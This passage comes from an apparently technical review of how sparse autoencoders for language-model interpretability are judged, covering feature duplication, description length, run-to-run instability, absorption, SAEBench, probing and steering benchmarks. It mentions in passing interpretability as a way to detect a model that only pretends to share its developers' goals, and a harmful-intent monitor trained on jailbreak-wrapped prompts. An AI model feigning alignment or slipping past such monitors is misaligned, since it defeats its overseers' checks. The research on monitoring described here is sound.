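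The figure of 1.64 shows where duplicates concentrate, not how common they are, so a dictionary with very few duplicates could also produce it. Two directions with a cosine of 0.7 are also about 46 degrees apart, so they could represent related but different concepts. Across pairs of features, direction similarity and description similarity had a rank correlation of only 0.42. The redundancy result comes from models with at most 2.7 billion parameters, and Zhang and Wang don't claim that it holds for larger ones.

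An SAE with about 65,000 features, trained on the small language model Pythia-160M, contains an example of duplicate features. One is active on the definite article "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". The first was active 316 times in the sample and the second 57 times, but they were active together only 7 times. The cosine similarity is 0.21 between their detectors and 0.74 between their directions. When Zhang and Wang added each direction, at equal size, to the model's activations in 18 prompts where neither feature was active, the logit of the word "aim" rose by an average of 0.56 for one feature and 0.61 for the other. The changes that the two directions caused across the measured outputs had a cosine similarity of 0.94.

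They call this pattern sharding: features with different triggers write nearly the same thing into the network. Sharding can occur even when the usual statistics look healthy, because only one shard is active at a time, which keeps L0 low, and no shard is dead. But the example can be read another way, since articles and possessives are different kinds of word, even though both signal that a noun is coming. The two features are well separated if concepts are defined by their triggers, but they split a single concept if concepts are defined by their effects. Both features would meet the 2023 standard. Applying the one-to-one standard requires first deciding what counts as one concept, and the grid does not help with that decision.

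### Description length

The five criteria also leave open how to trade one against another, for example whether a few more active features are worth a smaller dictionary. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) proposes a single measure for this, the length of the message needed to send a layer's activations to someone else. The message lists which features are active on each token and how strongly, then gives the dictionary's directions. The recipient adds up the directions, weighted by those strengths, to get the reconstruction. Among dictionaries that reconstruct the activations equally well, the best is the one with the shortest message.

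The cost per token is at most about

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

bits, where $D$ is the number of features in the dictionary, $\log_2 D$ is the number of bits needed to point to one of them, and $B$ is the number of bits for its strength. Take a dictionary of 4,096 features with 20 active on each token. Pointing to a feature takes 12 bits, since $2^{12}=4{,}096$, and with 8 bits for the strength each active feature costs 20 bits, which makes 400 bits per token. Now take 65,536 features with 15 active. Each costs $16+8=24$ bits, for a total of 360. The larger dictionary wins, provided that its reconstruction is as good. If it needed 17 active features, it would cost 408 bits and lose.

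Transmitting the larger dictionary's directions also takes more bits. If the activations have 768 dimensions and each number in a direction takes 8 bits, the additional 61,440 directions take about 377 million bits. At a saving of 40 bits per token, the larger dictionary makes up for these bits after about 9.4 million tokens, a small number compared with the billions on which researchers often train SAEs. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave these bits out for the same reason.

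Description length rules out the dictionary that Gao and colleagues warned about, which stores every activation as its own feature, because identifying one of its entries takes a great many bits. In Ayonrinde and colleagues' GPT-2 example, an SAE with 25,000 features and 65 active per token uses 1,405 bits, while sending the activation's 768 numbers directly takes 5,376. They report 13,993 bits for a dictionary with an entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, but they seem to have multiplied two terms that their formula adds. The formula gives about 2,006 bits, still more than the SAE uses. The comparison somewhat favors the SAE, because its reconstruction is approximate and the other two are exact.

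They also trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits and compared SAEs that had the same reconstruction error. Very sparse SAEs with large dictionaries learned features that looked like whole digits from the dataset, while SAEs with small dictionaries and many active features learned fragments or blurs. An SAE between these extremes gave the shortest message, and its features resembled pen strokes that several digits share. The result is encouraging, though the judgement that strokes are the right parts is based on looking at the pictures.

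A finer version of the measure counts the bits needed to say whether each feature is active. For a feature active on a fraction $p$ of inputs, this takes on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. Suppose that 10% of inputs are French and 10% are legal text, and that a dictionary has one feature for each. The cost is $2H(0.1)\approx 0.94$ bits per input, with an L0 of 0.20. The dictionary could instead have three features that are never active together: French legal text, other French text and other legal text. If the two properties are independent, 1% of inputs have both. L0 then falls to 0.19, but the message grows to about 0.95 bits. If 8% of inputs have both, L0 falls to 0.12 and the message shrinks to about 0.69 bits. Sparsity favours the combined feature in either case, while description length favours it only when the combination is common enough.

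The same calculation penalises duplicates. Two colour features that are never active on the same input, each active on 5% of inputs, take 0.57 bits to encode together, compared with 0.47 for a single feature active on 10%. Because a short message can still be hard to read, Ayonrinde and colleagues also require that a person be able to understand each feature without knowing which others are active. Otherwise, a person reading even a dictionary of 4,096 features would have over 8 million pairs to consider.

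The total-information measure that Bricken and colleagues tried and dropped in 2023 rested on a similar idea. SAEs with hundreds of features active per token could have a lower total than much sparser ones, because their reconstruction error was lower. The measure therefore favoured accuracy over the sparsity that makes an explanation readable. Ayonrinde and colleagues avoid this problem by first setting a permitted error and then comparing only the dictionaries that stay within it. Researchers still have to choose that limit, and a stricter one may well favour a different dictionary. Ayonrinde and colleagues also didn't test whether choosing the shortest message gives the most readable features in a language model, the test that the 2023 measure had failed.

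### Whether there is one right set

Requiring features to match the model's concepts assumes that the model has a definite set of concepts. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call such a set canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its members don't divide into smaller parts). If SAEs found a canonical set, training them repeatedly should produce the same features, and enlarging the dictionary beyond a certain size should add no new features.

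Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested the first of these expectations in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on the same MLP layer of Pythia-160M. Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random initial weights. Because an SAE's features have no natural order, Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm to match the two sets of features one-to-one so as to maximize average similarity. They did this once for the directions and once for the detectors. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

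Two SAEs that Paulo and Belrose trained on Pythia shared only 42% of their features. For SAEs with 131,072 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B, a larger model, 30% were shared. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, and about 35% of the features in a typical run still had no match in any of the other eight. Overlap was higher for ReLU SAEs than for TopK ones, rose with longer training and fell as the dictionary grew. Earlier studies had found that over 90% of features recurred, but they used smaller dictionaries and ReLU SAEs.

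Many of the unmatched features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, although its partner in the other SAE was almost unrelated to it. Features found in more runs had better descriptions on average, but a single dictionary clearly misses many features that a person could understand. This is strong evidence against concluding that a model lacks a concept because a dictionary has no feature for it.

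A low overlap could mean that each run draws a different sample from a large stock of real features. It could also mean that the runs describe the same information along different axes, just as one can locate a point on a map by its distance north and east or by its distance north-east and north-west. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found support for the second explanation in a large study across models, layers and types of SAE. Features that did not recur individually lay in regions of activation space that did recur. Stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while unstable ones mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. The disagreement between runs therefore affects the model's predictions less than the 42% figure suggests, though whether a researcher finds a particular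 rare concept may still depend on which run they use.

### Larger dictionaries

Leask and colleagues tested completeness by adding features from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the feature adds information the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. They tested eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 features. Features whose directions had a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every direction in the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstruction. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 fell below that threshold when compared with the smallest. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and the nearest direction in the smallest SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3.

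Smaller dictionaries miss some of the model's concepts. Larger ones add some of the missing concepts, but they also replace broad features with narrower ones. For example, the single base64 feature in Bricken and colleagues' smallest dictionary split into three in a larger one. This feature splitting is useful if the model treats the narrower features differently, but otherwise wasteful. Some features in the larger SAEs each resembled several features in a smaller one, which suggests that training had combined simple features into complex ones.

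Leask and colleagues use coloured shapes to explain why sparsity favours combined features. Three colours and three shapes need six features, and each coloured shape activates two of them. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination, such as "blue square", so that only one is active at a time. The nine features describe the same shapes as the six, but more sparsely. Minimising description length does not prevent this, because with 8 bits for each strength, the first formula above gives about 21 bits per shape for the six features and 11 for the nine.

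Leask and colleagues tested whether real features are combinations by training a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE rebuilt each direction from about four of 2,304 more basic ones. The feature for Albert Einstein was split into science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the features of an SAE of similar size trained directly on GPT-2.

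The meta-SAE result shows that many features have readable parts, but it is weaker evidence that the features aren't units. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the feature directions, so the parts leave out much of what distinguishes one feature from another. A model could also use Einstein as a single concept in some computations and use his link to Germany in others. Whether the feature is one concept or six depends on which computation a researcher wants to explain.

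### Absorption

Feature absorption is related to splitting but harder to notice. *A is for Absorption* (2024), by Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, describes general features that fail to activate on some specific cases because a more specific feature activates instead. For example, a feature for words that start with S might activate on nearly all such words but not on "short", which has its own feature. The description "starts with S" fits whenever the feature is active, so the exceptions appear only when someone checks the feature against all S-words or looks at the other features active on the missed ones. The gap in Bricken and colleagues' main Arabic feature at the prefix "al-" is another example.

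Chanin and colleagues studied spelling because the right answer is known for every word. They trained simple classifiers to recognise a word's first letter from a fixed number of SAE features, and counted a letter as split if one more feature made the classifier much better. Two features were much better than one for the letter L, but a second feature added almost nothing for N. They then looked for absorption, where a letter's own features did not activate on a word and another feature represented the letter instead. In Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, they found more absorption in wider and sparser SAEs.

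This happens because the training loss penalizes total feature strength. Suppose the word "short" contains two perpendicular directions, one for starting with S and one for the word itself, each at strength 1. Two separate features reconstruct it with a total strength of 2. A single feature pointing halfway between the two directions gives the same reconstruction with a strength of $\sqrt{2}\approx 1.41$, so the penalty is smaller. Since the word always starts with S, its feature can include the letter without losing anything, and the general S feature can stay inactive.

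Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, generalizes this reasoning. He studies the best possible solutions to the training problem with a penalty on total strength, ignoring the limits of any particular encoder. In such a solution, no feature can be active only when another one is. If a dictionary had one feature for dogs and another for labradors, which are always dogs, a small change would lower the loss. Training can either split "dog" into separate breeds or narrow the general feature to "dog, but none of the breeds with their own feature". Dorrell therefore treats absorption as a form of splitting.

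The same objective has two other odd consequences. In a one-dimensional case that he solves exactly, a quantity that is active more than half the time gets two features pointing in opposite directions, which matches pairs seen earlier in SAEs on Gemma 2. A search for directions with high cosine similarity would miss such a pair, although both features describe the same quantity. With an unlimited dictionary, features keep splitting until every distinct direction in the data has its own feature, so increasing the dictionary size does not lead to a natural stopping point.

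Dorrell checked his condition on an SAE for GPT-2. He found no violations among 3,700 features, or about 14 million ordered pairs, on the kind of text used for training. Violations appeared when he ran the same SAE on French text, German text or computer code. In one violation, a feature for French loan words was active so widely that it was on whenever a grammatical feature was. His conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and he tested them only on pairs and on samples of up to 100 features.

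These results count against using SAEs to decide what concepts a model has. An SAE may lack a general feature for dogs even if the model has one, because the training objective would remove it from the dictionary. The results are also a problem for the one-to-one standard, because many human concepts are nested, and the usual strength penalty rules out a dictionary that contains both a general concept and its special cases. For such concepts, better training would only bring the SAE closer to an optimum that fails the standard. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest a different code, which first records whether an animal is present and then, if so, whether it is a bird. That code is always shorter than one with separate features for birds and other animals, even though more features are active at once.

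### A theory on which one right set exists

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that unstable dictionaries are compatible with a single underlying set of features. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most $K$ features from a large fixed collection of "atoms", and that the atoms are different enough that the sum determines which ones are present. If the atoms also occur in rich enough combinations, no other dictionary can describe the activations exactly with fewer features per input. A smaller dictionary can describe them exactly only by using at least twice as many features on some inputs.

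Real SAEs are probably much smaller than the full collection of atoms. Peng and colleagues prove that a dictionary that is too small will still recover the most common atoms if its L0 is right and its reconstruction is close to the best possible. They illustrate the pressure on a small dictionary with a person who sees a tree beside a pavement every day and invents one word for the pair. This saves space until the person also needs a word for a tree on its own. The person then has two words, as many as if they had named the tree and the pavement separately.

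The theory makes three predictions. Many features in a small SAE should reappear in every larger one, SAEs trained on different data should share features that are common in both, and sufficiently large SAEs should contain general features as well as their special cases. Peng and colleagues tested these on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 features:

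- About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in each of the five larger sizes.
- SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59% of their directions. For principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variance, the median was 1% and the maximum 15%.
- For letter prefixes, cities and biological species, recovery at every level of the hierarchy was best in the two largest sizes.

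In one case, the feature for words starting with "a" got worse as the dictionary grew, then recovered at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active features as the largest, so the splitting may have come from too tight a limit on L0. This may also reconcile the results with Dorrell's. His objective penalizes every unit of activation strength, so a general feature adds to the penalty whenever it is active alongside a specific one. Peng and colleagues used TopK, which allows additional active features without penalty up to the limit.

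Their success rates look better than those of Paulo and Belrose partly because their tests are easier. They required a match in either directions or activations, while Paulo and Belrose required a match in both directions and detectors. The models also differ, and a vector for a whole text may have a simpler structure than the activation for a token in the middle of a network. The predictions are that "many" features should match, with no number given, so it is unclear what result would have refuted them.

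The falling overlap in larger dictionaries is also consistent with the theory. If the frequency of the atoms falls with the square of their rank, the proof guarantees a number of recovered atoms that grows with the square root of the dictionary's size. A dictionary four times as large is therefore guaranteed to recover only twice as many atoms, which is a smaller share of the total. Peng and colleagues found much better recovery than this in simulations, but the current theory allows runs to disagree a great deal.

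### Several decompositions, each useful for something

The main reply to the one-to-one standard is that a decomposition can be useful without being the only correct one. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. For example, someone who wants to detect encoded data needs a single feature for base64, while someone who studies how the model predicts the next character needs separate features for letters and digits. Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE's features as a practical way to divide up activation space rather than a complete list of what the model uses. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are really made of features, though they thought that finding the same features in a second model suggested the features had some existence beyond a single network.

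Under this reply, most of the five criteria still apply, but relative to a purpose. Once researchers have listed the concepts that matter for a task, they can still ask whether the dictionary covers them all and whether it splits any of them into several features. But they can no longer make claims about everything a model represents. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope that researchers could list all of a model's features and so verify, for example, that it will never lie. A dictionary that is merely useful can't support that conclusion, however good its individual features are.

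A direct test would track the features that now appear in only one run. If there is one underlying set, these features should be rare atoms or mixtures of atoms, and a much larger dictionary with a suitable L0 should contain them or their parts, whatever its random starting point. If each new run keeps producing readable features that no larger dictionary contains, the case for a single set becomes weak. The existing evidence leans slightly towards the second outcome, because the share of unmatched features fell as Paulo and Belrose added runs but seemed to level off above zero. However, they had only nine runs at one size, on one small model. Researchers also need to try Paulo and Belrose's strict matching rule on the embedding models, and to test the three predictions of Peng and colleagues on the activations of ordinary language models.

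Agreement between dictionaries would still not be enough, because SAEs trained with the same objective share its distortions. If every run absorbs "short" in the same way, the runs will agree on features that reflect the sparsity penalty. Researchers would also have to change the shared features and check that later layers respond to each one as a unit, more cleanly than they respond to other divisions of the same region of activation space.

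## The view that a decomposition must beat simpler tools at real tasks

Bricken and colleagues expected a good decomposition to let people monitor a network for a concept and change its behaviour in predictable ways. Simpler tools already do both. People can monitor for a concept with a linear probe, a classifier that learns from labelled examples to recognise the concept from a weighted sum of an activation's numbers. They can change what the model writes by putting an instruction in the prompt. Some researchers therefore judge a decomposition by whether it does such a job better than the simpler tool.

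*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) argues that if sparse autoencoders (SAEs) advance understanding, they should produce hard-to-fake improvements on a real task. The argument starts from the fact that nobody has a list of a model's true concepts. Researchers have mostly scored SAEs on proxies such as reconstruction error, which are easy to improve but may not track understanding.

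Google DeepMind's interpretability team applied similar reasoning to its own work. In a March 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues say they had invested heavily in SAEs without a clear way to tell how well they worked. They doubt that current SAEs find a model's true concepts, and aren't sure such concepts exist. They would still value an imperfect tool if it could reveal, for example, that a model only pretends to share its developers' goals. But they think a tool that will one day do that should already help with something that is hard to do without it. The team therefore looked for a task that could be described without mentioning interpretability. They would have been encouraged even if the SAE had done slightly worse than a simpler tool, as long as it was doing something different.

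The three conditions of the 2023 standard don't require comparing a dictionary with other tools. A dictionary could meet all three and still be a poor choice of monitor if one built from a hundred labelled examples works better. Task scores, however, don't measure understanding, since a tool can score highly without anybody knowing how it works.

### Eight measures in SAEBench

Developers of new SAE designs have usually compared them by how accurately they reconstruct activations at a given L0. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, offer a wider set of tests. They trained over 200 SAEs of seven types, with about 4,000 to 65,000 features, on Pythia-160M and the larger Gemma 2 2B. They then scored them on eight measures:

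| Measure | What the researchers do |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Replace activations with their reconstructions and see how well the model still predicts text |
| Automated interpretability | Have a language model describe a feature, then use the description to pick out texts that activate it |
| Sparse probing | Classify texts by a known concept, using one feature or a few |
| Absorption | Check how far other features stand in for a letter's main features on words that start with it |
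| Unlearning | Push features for hazardous biology to negative values and test what the model still knows |
| Spurious correlation removal | Ablate a few features to rid a classifier of an unwanted cue |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Ablate one class's features and see whether only that class's classifier suffers |
| RAVEL | Change one fact about a person or place while leaving other facts alone |

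Sparse probing tests whether an SAE has isolated a concept without being trained on labels for it. Karvonen and colleagues use 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising a language, a profession or the sentiment of a review. For each task, they run 4,000 training texts through the model and the SAE, and average each feature's strength over the tokens of a text. They then keep the feature whose mean differs most between texts with the concept and texts without it. With one feature, training the classifier only means choosing a cut-off, which they test on 1,000 new texts. All the SAEs scored much higher than the 0.65 of a baseline that uses single coordinates of the raw activation. But this baseline is weak, and the SAEs' scores were too close together to separate good designs from bad ones. Korznikov and colleagues use another control, dictionaries that are partly random.

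The test of removing a spurious correlation starts with a deliberately biased classifier. If every professor in its training biographies is a man and every nurse is a woman, the classifier learns to rely on gender as well as profession. Karvonen and colleagues set a small number of gender features to zero, typically 20, and pass the altered reconstruction to the same classifier. If those features hold all the information about gender and nothing else, the classifier can use only profession, and its accuracy at telling professions apart should improve. If hundreds of features carry information about gender, most of that information remains and the accuracy hardly changes. Steering would be a weaker test, because a large change to one or two features can alter a model's behaviour even when a concept is spread over many.

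RAVEL tests whether features separate related facts, such as a city's country and its language. A language model continues "Paris is in the country of" with "France". Karvonen and colleagues express the activations at "Paris" and "Tokyo" as features, copy some of Tokyo's feature values to Paris, and insert the result into the model. The model should now place Paris in Japan but still continue "People in Paris speak the language" with "French". To decide which features to copy, they train a mask, with one on-off switch per feature, on 7,000 examples and test it on 3,000 others. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. A reference method that also learns its own directions scored 0.87. Because the mask learns from labelled examples, a good score shows that some set of features separates the two facts, but not that a person reading the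 feature descriptions would have found that set.

### Better reconstruction, worse separation

The Matryoshka SAE shows the clearest mismatch between the proxy metrics and the other measures. It nests small dictionaries inside a large one and trains the small ones to reconstruct activations on their own. A small dictionary cannot hold every special case, so it has to keep general features, which the usual objective tends to break up as the dictionary grows.

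At L0 values between 40 and 200, Matryoshka SAEs had the best scores on five of the eight measures: absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. Anyone comparing only sparsity and reconstruction would reject them, because they reconstruct activations somewhat less accurately than TopK SAEs.

Dictionary size produced a similar mismatch. As the number of features rose from 4,000 to 65,000, loss recovered and automated interpretability generally improved for every type of SAE. Absorption got worse, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs, and most other types also became worse at removing spurious correlations. A researcher who relied on the first two metrics would have picked the largest dictionary and ended up with one that separates concepts less well. Karvonen and colleagues found the same decline when they ablated more than 20 features,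 which suggests that it didn't occur just because 20 features are a smaller share of a larger dictionary. They suspect that feature splitting and absorption caused it. The larger SAEs may also have been further from fully trained, since all the SAEs were trained on the same 500 million tokens.

The Matryoshka advantage often disappeared at L0 values above 200, where plain ReLU SAEs gave the best results for probing with a single feature. It also didn't appear in the test of removing spurious correlations on Pythia-160M, possibly because such a small model represents professions and demographics too weakly for the test to work. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise. They advise against combining the eight scores into one, because the right weights depend on what the SAE is for.

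Some of the benchmark's eight measures are closer to diagnostic tests than to practical tasks. For example, few people need an SAE to identify a word's first letter. Karvonen and colleagues also kept several tasks on which simpler methods outperform SAEs, because they wanted to cover a range of qualities. The SAE that scores highest on the benchmark can therefore still perform worse than a linear probe.

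### Detecting known concepts

Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes with baseline classifiers on 113 yes-or-no datasets. The tasks include deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, whether a tweet is happy and whether one sentence follows logically from another. The classifiers used Gemma 2 9B's activation at the last token of each text. The baselines were logistic regression (the usual linear probe) and four other standard methods. The SAE probes applied logistic regression to the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes.

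Anyone who tries enough SAEs will find one that beats the baseline on the test data by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues guarded against this by imitating a practitioner who has to choose a method before seeing the test data. For each dataset, they picked whichever baseline did best on validation data, a separate set of labelled examples, and recorded its test score. They then added SAE probes to the candidates and repeated the procedure. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe did best on validation data for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score was slightly lower than with the baselines alone.

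Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAEs to help more when the data were poor, because a classifier that can use only a few meaningful features has fewer chances to fit chance patterns in the training set. To test this, they cut the training data to as few as two examples, varied the share of positives from 5% to 95%, and gave up to half of the examples the wrong label. SAE probes brought no meaningful average gain in any of these settings. They also compared eight SAE designs, including Matryoshka. Newer designs tended to do slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. The large differences between designs in SAEBench did not lead to a clear gain in these probing tests.

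An earlier Anthropic study of a single dataset found a small advantage for SAE probes. It used each feature's highest value across the text, and its baseline used the highest value of each raw activation coordinate. Kantamneni and colleagues show that taking the maximum works poorly for raw coordinates. On 60 of their datasets, SAE probes that pooled features over the whole text beat the last-token baseline 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2% for SAE probes that used only the last token. When they added a stronger baseline, a probe that learns which tokens to attend to, the SAE win rate dropped to 8.7%. *Takeaways from Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the research, reports that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once the researchers had worked hard on the baseline.

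### Detecting concepts in unfamiliar text

Smith and colleagues chose a task on which they thought SAEs might have an edge, since a probe on a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on quirks of the training prompts. The task was to recognise that a user intends harm, even in a kind of prompt the classifier has not seen. The roughly 4,000 training prompts included harmful requests wrapped in jailbreaks (text designed to get round a model's refusals) and harmful-looking requests with a harmless purpose, such as counting the words in a dangerous question. The 3,850 prompts for the hardest test came from other datasets, with different jailbreaks and different harmless purposes.

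An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training data. About 20 features together could fit it and did well on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

This result has at least two possible explanations. The model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case the SAE could be working as intended while the probe uses a mixture of many concepts. Alternatively, the model may have the concept and the SAE failed to learn it. Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction, which avoids having to choose features. This probe also did significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts than a probe trained on the original activations, so at least part of the problem is that the SAE's reconstruction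 loses information.

A dictionary sometimes contains a suitable feature that the search misses. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for features that show whether a question can be answered from the text supplied with it. On the dataset used for the search, the best feature was right about 80% of the time and a linear probe about 90%. Neither was reliable on other datasets. Some features matched the probe on questions in a similar style, and some did well on questions about celebrities, where the probe did badly. Most did poorly on yes-or-no questions. In an earlier layer, they found features that worked well for yes-or-no questions, equations and celebrities, but the original search had not picked them. Combining several of the chosen features helped on familiar data but did not improve on the best single feature elsewhere.

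A feature can also be narrower than its description. Kantamneni and colleagues found one that detects the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99. When they translated the texts into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature doesn't respond to the French phrase. "Mentions of living rooms" accurately describes when the feature is active in English text, but a user who trusted that description would have deployed a monitor that fails in French.

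### Steering and the quality of labels

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares tools for detecting concepts and for steering models towards them. The concepts come from automatically written descriptions of SAE features, with 500 for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. A language model wrote texts expressing each concept, which gave the supervised methods 144 labelled training examples per concept. In the steering test, another language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so a response rated 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the overall score zero.

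| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE feature with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |

Difference in means takes the average activation on inputs with the concept, subtracts the average on inputs without it, and uses the result as a direction. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small number of additional weights. Both were better at steering than the SAE, and prompting was better than any other method.

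The SAE's low detection score is due in large part to choosing features by their descriptions. When Wu and colleagues instead used the labelled examples to find the best feature for each concept, the AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so the dictionary evidently contained much better features. But 0.917 is barely above the score from counting words, and finding those features took the same labelled examples that a linear probe needs. Better selection also didn't improve steering, where the score fell from 0.165 to 0.157.

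Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, got far better steering from the same family of SAEs. They labelled features with the tags that people attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For example, they labelled a feature "baseball" if it was often active in posts with that tag and rarely in others. For each site and layer, they discarded features with little effect on the output, kept the 50 best matches, and tuned the steering strength for each one. On several sites, the features scored close to the LoRA score from AxBench, but still below prompting.

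Jørgensen and Hansen acknowledge that this only partly answers Wu and colleagues. AxBench sampled its concepts from a long list of feature descriptions, while Jørgensen and Hansen tested only the best matches. Their labels were also simpler, and prompting also scored higher on them. Their result shows that a dictionary has some features that steer well, and that these can be missed when labels are poor. A user who wants to steer towards a particular concept still can't count on finding such a feature.

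### Discovering concepts nobody specified

In all these tests, a researcher names a concept and then looks for it. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that SAEs are better suited to finding concepts that the researcher could not have named in advance. They find it unsurprising that SAEs lose to simpler tools on known concepts. A probe on the original activation has an advantage because the SAE's reconstruction holds less information, and prompting steers well because developers train language models to follow instructions. But someone who doesn't know which concept matters can't write a prompt for it and has no labels for training a probe.

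One example is Movva's work on what makes people click on news headlines. The method trains an SAE on embeddings of the headlines, keeps the features that predict engagement, and has a language model describe them. Each description becomes a hypothesis, such as that headlines expressing surprise get more clicks. Competing methods included topic models, prompting a language model for ideas, and the same procedure without an SAE. The SAE version produced more statistically significant hypotheses, and human raters found them more helpful.

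The other main example uses a decomposition to explain a model's behaviour. Anthropic researchers studied a language model as it wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, features for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active, and the model ended that line with "rabbit". Interventions on the model confirmed that it plans the rhyme in advance. A researcher would have had little reason to train a probe for "rabbit" at that position.

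Peng and colleagues add that unreliable features can still be useful for discovery. Once researchers have used a feature to form a hypothesis about headlines, they can label headlines for the concept directly and test the hypothesis without the SAE. This test can expose false leads, but it doesn't reveal concepts for which the dictionary has no feature.

A supporter of task tests can accept the distinction and treat discovery as one more task, to be compared against simpler alternatives. The headline study included such alternatives, which makes it the stronger of the two examples by this standard, although one of the position paper's authors helped create the winning method. The headline study also used the SAE to learn about headlines and their readers rather than about how a language model computes. The rhyming study is about a model's computation, but Peng and colleagues report no failed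 attempt to make the same discovery with a simpler tool.

When researchers have tried simpler tools for discovery, the results have been closer to those of SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAE features to uncover a flaw in a dataset of human and machine-written text. The best feature separated the two with an AUC of 0.82 but responded mainly to full stops. The machine-written texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. An ordinary linear probe could have led them to the same conclusion, because when run over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it activated most on punctuation. Smith and colleagues also used an SAE to spot formatting differences between their harmful and harmless prompts, but think they could plausibly have found these without it, given more time. The advantage of SAEs might then be mostly speed, and a fair test would have to record how long each method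 takes.

Smith and colleagues lowered the priority of SAE research after their experiments, but they kept using SAEs for this kind of exploratory debugging. The difficulty of finding convincing wins over simple baselines concerned them more than any single negative result, because such wins should have been easier to find if SAEs were a large step forward. Peng and colleagues don't dispute the negative results, but they expect the wins to come from discovery. They accept that researchers who care mainly about steering and similar tasks have less reason to invest in SAEs.

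### Winning without explaining, and explaining without winning

The full-stop feature shows how a task score can mislead. If the task had been to separate human from machine-written text in that dataset, an AUC of 0.82 from a single feature would have looked like a success for the SAE. But the feature had nothing to do with what distinguishes the two kinds of writing, and it would fail on a dataset with consistent punctuation. Discovering this requires examining what the feature responds to. A high score from a simple tool is no better as evidence of understanding. The near-perfect probe for harmful intent is valuable as a monitor, but a researcher can't tell from its direction alone which aspects of a prompt it relies on.

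The AxBench results also show that a method can do well at one task and poorly at another. The linear probe was among the best methods at detecting whether a text contained a concept, but among the worst at steering the model to express it, below even the SAE. Prompting did well at both, but an instruction to mention baseball gives no information about how the network represents baseball.

A feature can also be informative without raising the score. One of Kantamneni and colleagues' datasets labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, and one SAE feature seemed to respond to ungrammatical text. Its activations often didn't match the labels, and many of the sentences it flagged did look ungrammatical. Three language models judged 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority verdict differed from the official label for 25% of them. Logistic regression had flagged similar errors. Against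 the corrected labels, it and the single feature had about the same overall accuracy, but the feature was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences. Average accuracy over the whole dataset hides this difference, which could matter a great deal to someone who suspects their labels are wrong.

Kantamneni and colleagues also point out that even a dictionary of the model's true features might be only slightly better than a linear probe on such tasks, since the probe can already combine all the information in the activation. If so, losing to the probe is weak evidence about whether the features are the right ones. They suggest testing this on models trained to play board games, where researchers know the relevant features from the rules. Researchers could give one probe the true features and another the raw activations to see how much a perfect dictionary would help.

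## Testing whether a description fits when a feature is active

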